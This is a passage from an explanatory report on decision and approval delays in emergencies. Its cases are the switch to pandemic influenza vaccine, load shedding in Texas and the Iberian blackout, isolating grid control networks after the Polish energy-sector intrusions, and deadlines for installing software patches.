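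In 2020 Rockman and colleagues found it still unclear how a switch would happen. They expected the governments of countries with factories to decide, and warned that this could make global coordination difficult or impossible. They counted 57 countries with pandemic plans. A WHO pandemic declaration would activate 55 of those plans, but only 13 of the 57 countries could make their own vaccine, so the other 44 would depend on a decision made abroad.

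WHO's member states have since amended the International Health Regulations, the agreement that governs these declarations. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and created a level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", which the director-general can declare after consulting an emergency committee. The disease must be communicable and require rapid and coordinated international action. It must also be doing, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely across several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption.

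Because a high risk is enough, WHO could declare a pandemic emergency before the virus had spread as widely as Phase 6 required. But the conditions about health systems and disruption require officials to judge severity, which they could not do with confidence in the spring of 2009. A declaration also does not oblige any factory to switch, although a supply contract could use it as a condition. The United States, which has several influenza vaccine factories, rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

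### Newer vaccines and the forced choice

Some newer vaccines need neither eggs nor a seed virus. Makers of recombinant vaccines put a gene from the virus into cells, such as insect cells, which produce the vaccine's protein. They can start from the genetic sequence alone, which Rockman and colleagues estimate is three to four weeks quicker than preparing and testing the 2009 seed virus.

When manufacturers are ready to start sooner, a slow decision can hold up production for longer. If they had been ready three or four weeks before 27 May 2009, they would have waited five or six weeks for the declaration of 11 June instead of about two. Not all of that wait would have delayed the first injection, because testing and later processing bring most kinds of influenza vaccine to the public at around the same time. As those steps get faster, more of the wait will delay the first injection. The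 57 days that passed before the 2009 declaration would take up more than half of the 100 days that the international target allows for having a vaccine ready.

Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which carry instructions for the body's cells to make a viral protein, also need only a genetic sequence. The first volunteer received Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. A factory that normally makes mRNA vaccines for other diseases could switch to making pandemic influenza vaccine while the egg factories kept making seasonal vaccine. Nobody would then have to choose between the two influenza vaccines, though the other mRNA products might run short.

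That helps only up to the capacity of the mRNA factories. When Rockman and colleagues wrote, 85 to 90 per cent of influenza vaccine doses were still made in eggs, and a shortage of filling lines would hold back mRNA vaccines as much as egg-based ones. American support for mRNA technology has also weakened. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

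### The swine flu programme of 1976

The best argument for deliberation comes from a vaccine that the United States ordered quickly and did not need. In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught an influenza virus resembling the one believed to have caused the 1918 pandemic, and it killed one of them. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

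Vaccinations began on 1 October, although more than six months had passed without a further outbreak. The pandemic never came, but by 16 December clinics had vaccinated more than 40 million people. The government suspended the programme that day after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Investigators later attributed about one additional case to the vaccine for every 100,000 people who received it.

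Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the programme for the government, criticised officials for deciding more in March than they had to. Officials had to order production early to have vaccine by the autumn, but they could have waited until the doses existed to decide whether to inject them. They could have used the months of manufacture to look for further cases without adding any oversight latency.

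Some advisers suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Officials rejected this because they feared that an epidemic would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. Storage would have delayed all vaccinations until after the virus was detected again. But if the doses had stayed in storage, the government would have lost money and nobody would have developed Guillain-Barré syndrome from them.

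The 2009 vaccines again showed why the decision to inject needs its own careful consideration. Doctors detected narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleepiness, in some Swedish children who had received a version containing AS03, an ingredient that boosts the immune response. A rare effect like this may appear only after very many people have had the vaccine, so deliberating somewhat longer beforehand might not reveal it.

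### Starting manufacture at risk

Manufacture at risk means making doses before a regulator has approved them and before anyone has decided to use them. The buyer loses the money if the vaccine fails its trials or the threat fades, but if the vaccine works, the doses are ready when approval comes.

In 2009, US federal planners scheduled separate decisions on buying the bulk ingredients for an H1N1 vaccine, filling the vials and vaccinating the public. Pharmaceutical Processing World reported that the health department ordered a further $884 million of ingredients that summer under contracts dating from 2004. The ingredients were for use only if a vaccination campaign proved necessary. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, said the purchase would give flexibility "if a program is recommended", in a statement carried by Disabled World's *H1N1 Vaccine Ingredients Purchased by HHS*.

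Some of this money bought vaccine that nobody used. Manufacturers produced 162 million doses for the American public, but people received only 90 million of them, according to a CDC spokesperson quoted by the National Academies. A shorter deliberation in May or June would probably not have reduced the waste, because much of the supply came after the peak.

In the COVID-19 programme, the US government went further and paid companies to manufacture vaccines that were still in large trials. The FDA authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, and vaccinations began three days later. Regulators had taken months to gather and examine the evidence, but companies were manufacturing doses for much of that time.

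Regulators have begun to allow something similar at an earlier step. Under WHO guidelines revised after 2009, laboratories may ship a seed virus before finishing all its safety tests, if a risk assessment supports this. A national regulator may also let large-scale production begin before the tests are complete.

These measures keep the approval to use a vaccine from delaying the first dose. They do less to speed up the order to start production. COVID-19 vaccine manufacturers mainly risked money, because they had no seasonal COVID-19 vaccine to give up. An egg factory that switched to a new virus halfway through its seasonal campaign would also lose doses that people will need the following winter. Governments can reduce the losses from starting early by paying in advance for spare capacity or a second type of factory. Where they have not, someone still has to decide in the first weeks of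 an outbreak whether the new virus justifies the loss.

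## Isolating parts of a power grid and its control systems

An electricity grid can collapse within minutes or even seconds, so most of its defences either act automatically or depend on whoever is on duty in the control room. By contrast, a day's delay in ordering a vaccine adds little to the months it takes to make one.

Engineers use "isolation" for two actions. Electrical isolation means opening circuit breakers to stop power flowing to a faulty line, a group of customers or a whole region. Network isolation means cutting the links between the grid's control computers and other computers. The control computers are part of the grid's operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and substations. A substation can keep supplying a town after its owner disconnects it from the internet, and cutting off the town's power does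 not remove an intruder from the substation's computers.

### Protective relays and load shedding

All the generators on a connected alternating-current grid turn in step. The current completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls.

A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the reading leaves a permitted range. Many relays protect a single machine. For example, running too slowly can damage a generator's turbine, so a relay disconnects the generator if the frequency stays low. This saves the machine but leaves the rest of the grid with even less power.

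Load shedding means deliberately cutting power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Relays can do it automatically, typically opening the breakers half a second after the frequency crosses a set threshold. Operators can also order it, as they do in a rolling blackout. They usually order the cuts when the frequency falls slowly and leave fast falls to the relays, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards.

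Automatic load shedding is a triggered defence, so it has no decision delay. The table gives the Texas settings at the time of the 2021 emergency.

| Frequency falls to | What happens |
|---|---|
| 59.7 Hz | Customers who have agreed to provide emergency reserves disconnect automatically |
| 59.4 Hz | Generators may disconnect after nine minutes at this level or below |
| 59.3 Hz | Relays cut at least 5% of demand |
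| 58.9 Hz | The cut rises to at least 15% |
| 58.5 Hz | The cut rises to at least 25% |
| 58.4 Hz | Generators may disconnect after 30 seconds |
| 58.0 Hz | Generators may disconnect after two seconds |
| 57.5 Hz | Generators may disconnect at once |

Under these settings, when the frequency is between 59.4 and 59.3 Hz, the generators' nine-minute timers are running but the relays have not yet begun to shed load. If the frequency stays in that band, a person has to order the cuts.

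### Nine minutes in Texas

The frequency entered that band early on 15 February 2021. Severe cold had disabled power plants across Texas and reduced gas supplies to others, while demand for heating had set a winter record the evening before. The state's grid has only weak links to neighbouring grids, so its operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), could import little power.

Reserves fell below the first emergency level at 12:09 a.m., and ERCOT declared an emergency at 12:15. It called on customers who had agreed to use less power, but generators kept failing. At 1:18 reserves fell below the level that justifies cutting off other customers. At 1:20 the operators ordered the first cut, of 1,000 megawatts (MW) out of a demand of about 64,000. By 1:26 the frequency was back at 60 Hz. The decision delay was therefore about two minutes, and the action delay was at most six.

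Between 1:35 and 1:44 the grid lost more than 1,500 MW of generation, and the frequency fell again. The operators ordered larger cuts minutes apart, reaching a total of 10,500 MW by 2 a.m. Meanwhile the frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz and stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generators, roughly a quarter of demand. FERC and NERC conclude that this could have blacked out the whole Texas grid.

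The operators therefore gave their orders less than five minutes before the timers might have run out. Relays might have shed load automatically before then, since the frequency bottomed out just above their 59.3 Hz threshold. But if the frequency had stayed just above that threshold, the relays would not have acted and the timers would have kept running.

Automatic and manual cuts also draw on the same customers. Those who have already reduced their use at an operator's request cannot disconnect again when the frequency falls to 59.7 Hz. Texas companies were supposed to reserve a quarter of demand for the relays, and to protect hospitals, police stations and other critical users from manual cuts. As the emergency continued, they ran short of other circuits and had to cut some reserved for the relays, which weakened the automatic defence against a further fall in frequency.

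The cuts lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, either from the cuts or from storm damage to local lines. At least 210 people died, and most of the deaths had some connection with the outages. Some cuts may have made the shortage worse. Many gas facilities had not registered as critical users, so power companies could cut off their electricity without knowing that power plants depended on their gas. FERC and NERC could not establish how often this happened. The companies had to prepare their lists of critical users before the emergency, so a quicker order to cut power would not have corrected them.

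### Authority to act without asking

The ERCOT operators could order the cuts without asking a politician or a regulator. NERC's mandatory standard TOP-001 requires grid operators to keep their area reliable by acting themselves or instructing other companies. Those companies must obey unless this is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. Another standard, EOP-011, requires an emergency plan that includes manual load shedding fast enough for the emergency.

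These standards amount to pre-authorisation, which is permission given before an emergency for a named person or machine to act without asking again. ERCOT warned the state's utility regulator on the morning of 14 February that it might have to declare an emergency, but it did not have to wait for a reply. The oversight latency of the first cut was therefore at most the two minutes the operators took. Society had debated the rules for load shedding long before the emergency, and a regulator could afterwards examine how the operators had used them.

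An order must still pass through several companies. ERCOT decides how much load to shed, each transmission company takes a share, and local companies choose the circuits. Practice can shorten this part of the action delay. The operator of the neighbouring grid, which covers much of the central United States, sends its companies an electronic test order every quarter and runs a full exercise every year. ERCOT cancelled its winter 2020 load-shedding drills because of the pandemic.

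### Twenty-four seconds in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, a blackout in continental Spain and Portugal left more than 50 million people without power. It began with high voltage rather than low frequency. A panel of 49 experts published its final findings in March 2026. ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's national high-voltage grids, summarised them in *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

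Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure that pushes current through a line. On an alternating-current grid, it depends partly on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment in every cycle without doing useful work. High-voltage lines that carry little power produce reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. Large coils called shunt reactors absorb reactive power, which brings the voltage down. Power plants can absorb it too, if their controls allow.

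Half an hour before the blackout, power on the Spanish grid began to swing. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. Many lines then carried less power, so the voltage rose. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings. At 12:32 p.m. only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and had too little time.

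The rules for power plants made the voltage rise harder to control. Spain required wind and solar plants to keep their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power just when more absorption was needed to limit the voltage. Spain also let its 400-kilovolt (kV) network run as high as 435 kV at times, while the limit in Portugal was 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left almost no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which relays could disconnect them. The table combines the panel's times with those in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report.

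| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW begins to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect; the link to Morocco has already gone |
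| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The lines to France and Morocco disconnected 24 seconds after the first major disconnection and 81 seconds after the voltage began to rise, so the operators had at most 81 seconds to act. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and set off the relays at the next plant. Some relays disconnected their plants at voltages the rules required the plants to withstand, and others acted without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

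As the generators disconnected, the frequency also fell, and automatic load shedding began in both countries. It worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers helps supply match demand, but it also leaves the lines carrying less power, which tends to raise the voltage. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns that on a grid where voltage is already too high, automatic load shedding can speed up the collapse. It can also disconnect customers' rooftop solar panels, removing generation that the grid needs. The expert panel says only that load shedding could not stop this collapse. In June 2025, Spain's grid operator had similarly concluded that its defences had worked as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

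Electrical isolation did protect the rest of Europe. Relays cut the lines once Spain and Portugal had fallen out of step, and outside the peninsula only a small part of southern France briefly lost power. But a region that separates from its neighbours must balance its own supply and demand. On 4 July 2025, an overloaded line in the Czech Republic disconnected and the affected area lost its two remaining links to the wider grid. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), the gap between generation and demand was so large that automatic load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area collapsed immediately. Operators who cut a region off to protect it from an attack elsewhere would face the same problem if that region normally imported much of its power.

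### Which decisions came too late

During the last 24 seconds in Spain, faster approval would have helped only if a machine had also done the switching. The expert panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors. France's grid operator already uses it for about half of its shunt reactors, according to EPRI. During a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, local controllers switched 35 devices in quick succession, which helped to prevent a collapse. But designers have to size and place the equipment carefully, because switching too much at once can push the voltage too far the other way.

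The operators had more time earlier in the day. The voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30, and before the blackout they made more than 100 manual switching operations that affected it. They also asked Portugal to take less power and tried to start more gas or other thermal plants. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that Portugal's operator would not reduce the flow before 12:45. The quickest thermal plant needed about 90 minutes to warm up, and it had started only minutes before the collapse.

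That plant would have had to start warming up at about 11:02, half an hour after the voltage first became unstable, to be ready by 12:32. The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but they do not show that one extra plant would have been enough. If Portugal had agreed earlier, that might not have helped at all, because reducing exports had already raised the voltage. It would be wrong to count the whole wait for Portugal as time that could have saved the grid.

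An even earlier opportunity came the previous night, when a generator became unavailable and nobody replaced it. The number of plants scheduled to help control the voltage on 28 April was the lowest of the year. A person then had hours to consider whether another plant was worth the cost.

Formal authority may not be enough if operators are reluctant to use it. EPRI reviewed recordings of calls between control rooms in which Spanish operators said they had too few plants that could control the voltage in the south, and described the market's ranking of plants by price as an obstacle to getting more. The recordings do not show whether the operators thought they were allowed to override the ranking. This evidence should be treated with some caution because the electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review and supplied some of the data, and the recordings came from Endesa. Both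 companies own power plants in Spain, and the expert panel found that some conventional plants had not controlled the voltage as required.

Both of these emergencies happened without an attacker. But someone who gained control of several power plants could disconnect them deliberately. On a grid with as little margin as Spain's, the other plants might then disconnect too, before anyone in a control room understood why.

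### Disconnecting control systems in stages

Network isolation aims to keep an attacker from reaching the equipment. In July 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia and several allied countries, including the United States and Canada, published detailed advice on how to do it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* advises companies that run critical infrastructure (CI) to be able to disconnect their most important control systems from every other network and still provide an essential service.

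A company first lists its vital systems and the customers who depend on them most, such as military sites. It then groups its networks by importance and trust, and records every connection between the vital systems and anything else, such as a supplier's remote access, a cloud service or a link to another utility.

The next step is to build points where staff can safely break those connections. This may be difficult because control systems often share equipment with the office network. For example, if the server that checks passwords is in the office network, disconnecting that network may lock engineers out of the control system. Shared clocks, backups and storage can cause similar problems. The guidance therefore distinguishes physical separation, in which the two networks share no active equipment, from isolation, which means disconnecting them while the vital systems keep running.

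For a fictional electricity transmission company, the agencies set out five stages:

1. Stop staff outside the company's premises from connecting to the control systems.
2. Stop remote connections from computers on the premises as well.
3. Disconnect the control systems from all other kinds of network, including the office network.
4. Disconnect less important links between the company's control systems and those of other organisations.
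5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The early stages cause relatively little disruption, so a company can take them on weak evidence. It can stop remote working when it hears of attacks on similar companies, while it investigates whether an intruder has reached its own network. Any further delay in deciding on complete isolation then does less harm, because the attacker has fewer ways in.

The agencies advise companies to define the trigger for each stage in advance and include it in their incident response plans. The guidance gives no sample triggers and does not specify who should have the power to order each stage. A company could follow the advice and still require its chief executive to approve complete isolation. If an attack came at night, staff would know when to ask for approval but would still have to wait for it.

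A grid company has good reasons to hesitate over the last stage. Isolation interrupts the automatic exchange of data with other utilities and the organisations that schedule power plants, so people have to do more by hand. This could make an electrical emergency harder to manage, even while isolation protects against a cyberattack. Isolated systems also miss software patches, and outside specialists can see less of what is happening. Staff who carry files in on portable drives may bring in malicious software, especially if the machines that scan the drives have stopped receiving updates. One-way data links can keep some information flowing, but they need expert design.

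Not every company can isolate itself fully, because some essential services depend on the internet and a grid company's sites may be hundreds of kilometres apart. The guidance tells such companies to treat a telecommunications provider's network as potentially hostile, encrypt everything they send over it and prepare to rebuild their control systems quickly.

An untested isolation plan may fail when needed. The agencies recommend isolating all vital systems together in a test, because disconnecting them one at a time may not reveal how they depend on each other. A company should also keep a paper copy of the plan. Once it has disconnected the systems, it has to keep checking that no forgotten link still connects them to another network.

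### The attacks on Polish energy sites

Attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 show how hard it can be to know when to isolate. Amid snow and low temperatures, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), because their only purpose was destruction. The attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

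The intruders got into the wind and solar farms through internet-facing firewalls that lacked multi-factor authentication. At many sites, they then used default passwords to damage the controllers that let the regional grid company monitor and command the farm. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, in effect a crude form of isolation, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the intruders had enough access to disrupt generation as well. Losing all 30 farms would still not have destabilised the national grid at that time.

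The intrusion at the large heat plant was more serious, and its first signs dated from the spring. Investigators could not confirm that the same group was behind the activity in both the spring and December. When the attackers finally tried to erase data across the plant's network, security software on its computers blocked them. A senior minister said that the campaign had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. That is more alarming than CERT Polska's assessment of the wind and solar farms, though the minister's figure matches the number of people who depended on the heat plant.

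A third part of the campaign stayed hidden for longer. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The intruder's activity that day began at about 5:30 a.m., and at around 7:00 the controllers for a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped. The intruder had set new passwords on them, so staff could not restart them normally. An automated attack then made ten pieces of network equipment unreachable.

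The staff began repairs at about 7:30. They reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded backup copies of the programs. The outage was short, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

The staff did this without realising that anyone had attacked them. Maintenance was under way, and they assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. They still made the repair quickly, because resetting the controllers was a suitable response to either cause. They only had to notice that the turbine had stopped before they could begin.

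Isolating the plant would have required a better diagnosis. CERT Polska does not describe anyone deliberately disconnecting the plant, and the intruder remained in the plant's network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after repairs began. During that time the intruder might have been able to stop the controllers again. The repairs also erased the controllers' logs, which would have helped investigators.

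The best time to disconnect the plant would have been before 29 December. The intruder had started exploring the network on 18 December and had reached three of its controllers by 25 December. The intruder got in from a compromised wind farm, through a private mobile data network that a regional grid company ran for communication with energy sites. Any device on the mobile network could contact any other, including a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory-set password.

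A company that followed the five-stage example could easily have left this route open at first. Stopping remote work and unplugging the office would not have closed it, because it linked the plant's control systems to those of another organisation. To close it, the company would have had to reach the fourth or fifth stage and know that the connection existed. The Australian guidance asks companies to map such links in advance. After the attack, CERT Polska advised companies to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they cannot check its security.

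### When a presidential order could help

American grid companies can shed load or disconnect their control systems without a federal order. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, also lets the Secretary of Energy order companies to take emergency measures during a "grid security emergency", such as a cyberattack, a physical attack or an electromagnetic pulse that threatens critical parts of the grid. The President must first identify the emergency in writing. The Secretary may then issue the order without notice or a hearing, but should consult the industry and other authorities beforehand as far as the urgency allows.

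Two senior officials must therefore decide before a company receives an order, and the law sets no deadline for either. Even if the order arrived only an hour after the first sign of trouble, the nine minutes in Texas would have run out long before. In that hour, Spain and Portugal would have been without power for almost the whole time, and staff at the smaller Polish plant would have spent half of it on repairs.

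The procedure is better suited to an attack that officials discover before it does damage. The law covers imminent danger as well as an emergency that has begun, so a President can act before the power fails. Intruders were inside the smaller Polish plant for 11 days before they stopped its turbine. If an American intelligence agency found intruders in several companies at that stage, an order to isolate could arrive in time even if officials deliberated for a day or two. The main danger would then be failing to notice the intruders.

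An order could also be useful after the first damage, when an attack continues for days or companies have to restore a large part of the grid. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it if the President confirms that the need continues.

The need for a presidential decision does not delay actions that operators can take themselves, but it can delay measures that a company would not take on its own, such as running isolated for a week because of a secret warning about someone else's network. The law protects companies from penalties under federal electricity rules for what they do to comply with an order, and gives them a way to recover some of the cost. This makes expensive precautions easier for companies to accept, but may also encourage them to wait for an order when they could act sooner.

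## Releasing and installing software patches

Disconnecting a computer keeps intruders away from a flaw in its software, but the flaw remains when someone reconnects the computer. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. People in several organisations have to make decisions before the patch is running, and attackers may be using the flaw in the meantime.

A patch is less useful once attackers are inside a computer, because "applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor", according to a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) statement quoted in The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. If the attack starts when criminals first use the flaw against anyone, the time for protecting each computer with a patch runs from then until they reach that computer.

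### From discovery to restart

The table follows a flaw that a researcher finds and reports.

| Step | What happens | Human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder tells the software's maker | Is the flaw real, and is it worth reporting? |
| Fix | Programmers confirm the flaw and change the code | How to remove it without breaking anything else |
| Release | The maker publishes the patch | When to publish, and how much to reveal |
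| Testing | The user tries the patch on a spare machine | Whether it is safe to install |
| Scheduling | The user picks a time when the computer can stop | Whether the risk justifies an interruption |
| Installation | The computer copies the new code | None, if updates are automatic |
| Restart | The new code replaces the old code in memory | Often the user's or administrator's decision |

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

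People who use phones and web browsers have few of these choices to make. The device usually downloads and installs the patch automatically, but the restart may still depend on a person. On 16 June 2026 Google released a version of its Chrome browser with 33 security fixes, seven of them for critical flaws. ENKVA's newsletter issue *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026) advised people who manage other companies' computers to force a relaunch rather than wait for users to restart.

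Restarting a server interrupts everyone using it, and a patch may break other programs that relied on the old code. Administrators therefore often test the patch first and schedule the restart, and in many companies a manager or committee must approve the change.

Before patching a medical device such as an infusion pump, a hospital generally has to wait for the manufacturer to check that the patch doesn't affect treatment. The FDA does not usually need to review a change made only to improve security, so the wait is mostly for the manufacturer's tests and for a time when no patient is using the device.

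Operational technology can take longer still to patch, because a turbine's controller may have to keep running until the turbine stops for maintenance. NERC's standard CIP-007 gives North American grid companies 35 days to assess a new patch for their more important control systems, then another 35 days to install it or plan how to limit the risk without it.

### Choosing what to fix first

No large organisation can install every patch at once. By mid-November 2026 the number of software flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, attributes most of the increase to AI.

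Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, so a company that fixed all of them would fix about 70 for every one that attackers use. If companies waited to see which flaws attackers use, the first victims would find out too late. Someone has to predict which flaws matter, and a wrong prediction can delay an important patch for longer than a slow approval would.

CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, often called the KEV catalogue, which lists flaws that it has confirmed attackers are using. Federal agencies used to have two or three weeks to fix most of them, though CISA had already set three-day deadlines for 31, according to runZero, a security company. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which bases the deadline on four criteria:

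- **Exposure:** strangers can reach the computer through a public network such as the internet.
- **Known exploitation:** the flaw is in CISA's catalogue.
- **Automation:** an attacker can reliably automate the attack, from finding a target to breaking in.
- **Total control:** the flaw gives the attacker complete control of the software or reveals everything on the system.

The resulting deadlines appear in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, which has a row for each of the 16 combinations. They reduce to the following:

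| Criteria met | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| Any two, except automation with total control | 14 days |
| Known exploitation only | 14 days |
| Automation with total control | 60 days |
| Exposure only, or automation only | 60 days |
| Total control only, or none | Next scheduled major upgrade |

In some of the three-day cases, staff must also check whether an intruder has already got in. This applies when attackers are known to be using the flaw, the flaw gives them total control, and either the computer is exposed or the attack can be automated, or both.

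AI is part of CISA's reason for the shorter deadlines, but it isn't one of the criteria. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that defenders cannot take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit autonomously and in large numbers. AI seems most likely to affect the automation criterion. For example, a flaw that meets only the exposure criterion has a 60-day deadline, which falls to 14 days if attackers learn to automate the attack. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, already tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they cannot.

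Butera also said CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours because three days was fast but agencies would be able to meet it, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems*. The medical stockpile's planners chose their 12-hour delivery target in much the same way.

Whether agencies can meet the deadline depends partly on how often it applies. At one large agency, CISA found that only 1 per cent of cases fell into the three-day category and that more than 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the CISA section responsible for the catalogue and now works for runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He doubts that more than a hundred agencies could meet them, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Agencies do not have to meet the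 new deadlines until 7 December 2026, so it is not yet clear how often the three-day deadline will apply or how many agencies will meet it.

Sorting the flaws also takes work. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had published ratings for only 45.8 per cent of recorded flaws when it issued the directive. For the rest, agencies would have to judge for themselves whether an attack could be automated and what its technical impact would be. VulnCheck sells automated ratings that it says cover 90 per cent of flaws, so it benefits if agencies find the rating difficult.

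### When the three days begin

According to ENKVA, an agency's time to patch a flaw starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue or when the agency finds it on a computer, whichever comes first. Weekends count towards that time. Attackers may have started using the flaw much earlier.

One of the flaws CISA listed that June was in a LiteSpeed add-on for web-hosting servers. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw in May. CISA added it to its catalogue on 15 June and set a deadline of 18 June for fixing it. An organisation that first learned of the flaw from the catalogue and fixed it on the deadline would have taken three days from the listing but at least 18 from the first attacks, and most of the difference is detection delay.

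Attackers sometimes use a flaw before there is a patch to install. This happened with Oracle's PeopleSoft, a widely used business program, which Oracle patched on 10 June. Until then, faster approval by Oracle's customers could not have helped. CISA listed the flaw two days after the patch, with a deadline of 15 June.

The law firm Wiley Rein called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It pointed out that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that attackers exploit before the catalogue lists them, or flaws with no patch. An agency can take the affected computer off the internet in the meantime, which may also lengthen the deadline. For a flaw that meets every criterion except total control, doing so extends the deadline from three days to 14.

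CISA recommends moving faster than the deadline requires. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, it advises staff in the most urgent cases to decide within two hours of the listing whether the flaw needs an urgent response and a search for intruders. It also advises them to apply critical patches within 24 hours, but only after copying any evidence that would disappear when the computer loses power. This step delays the patch to preserve evidence, not to get permission, because patching first could lose the best evidence that someone had already used the flaw.

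### How long patching takes

Most organisations are far slower. The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, quoted by CyberScoop, covers more than 13,000 organisations. They fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Full remediation is a strict test, since missing one machine is enough to fail it. But the 43-day median may make organisations look faster than they are. If nearly three-quarters of the flaws were never fully fixed, the median presumably covers only the rest.

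*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that Verizon's researchers used more than a billion records from the security company Qualys. CISO Platform reports that even in well-run programmes, 60 to 70 per cent of individual cases were still open after seven days. A three-day deadline would therefore require a large change in practice.

Attackers often exploit flaws before defenders patch them. The security company Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws fell. That measure probably overstates how long defenders have to patch, because CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it.

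Action1's *CISA BOD 26-04* reports that attackers used 28.3 per cent of flaws with public attack code within 24 hours of disclosure. Action1 sells patching software, and the figure should not be applied to all flaws, because those with public attack code are more dangerous than most. But if attackers use a flaw on the first day, even a patch installed within CISA's three days may come too late for some computers.

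A simple explanation for why patching slowed in 2025 is that organisations had more to patch. The median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's catalogue to fix, up from 11. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted attacks, so those attacks do not explain the slowdown.

### More flaws than people can check

AI has since made flaws much easier to find, but people still check most of the results. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software and reports the flaws it finds to each project's maintainers.

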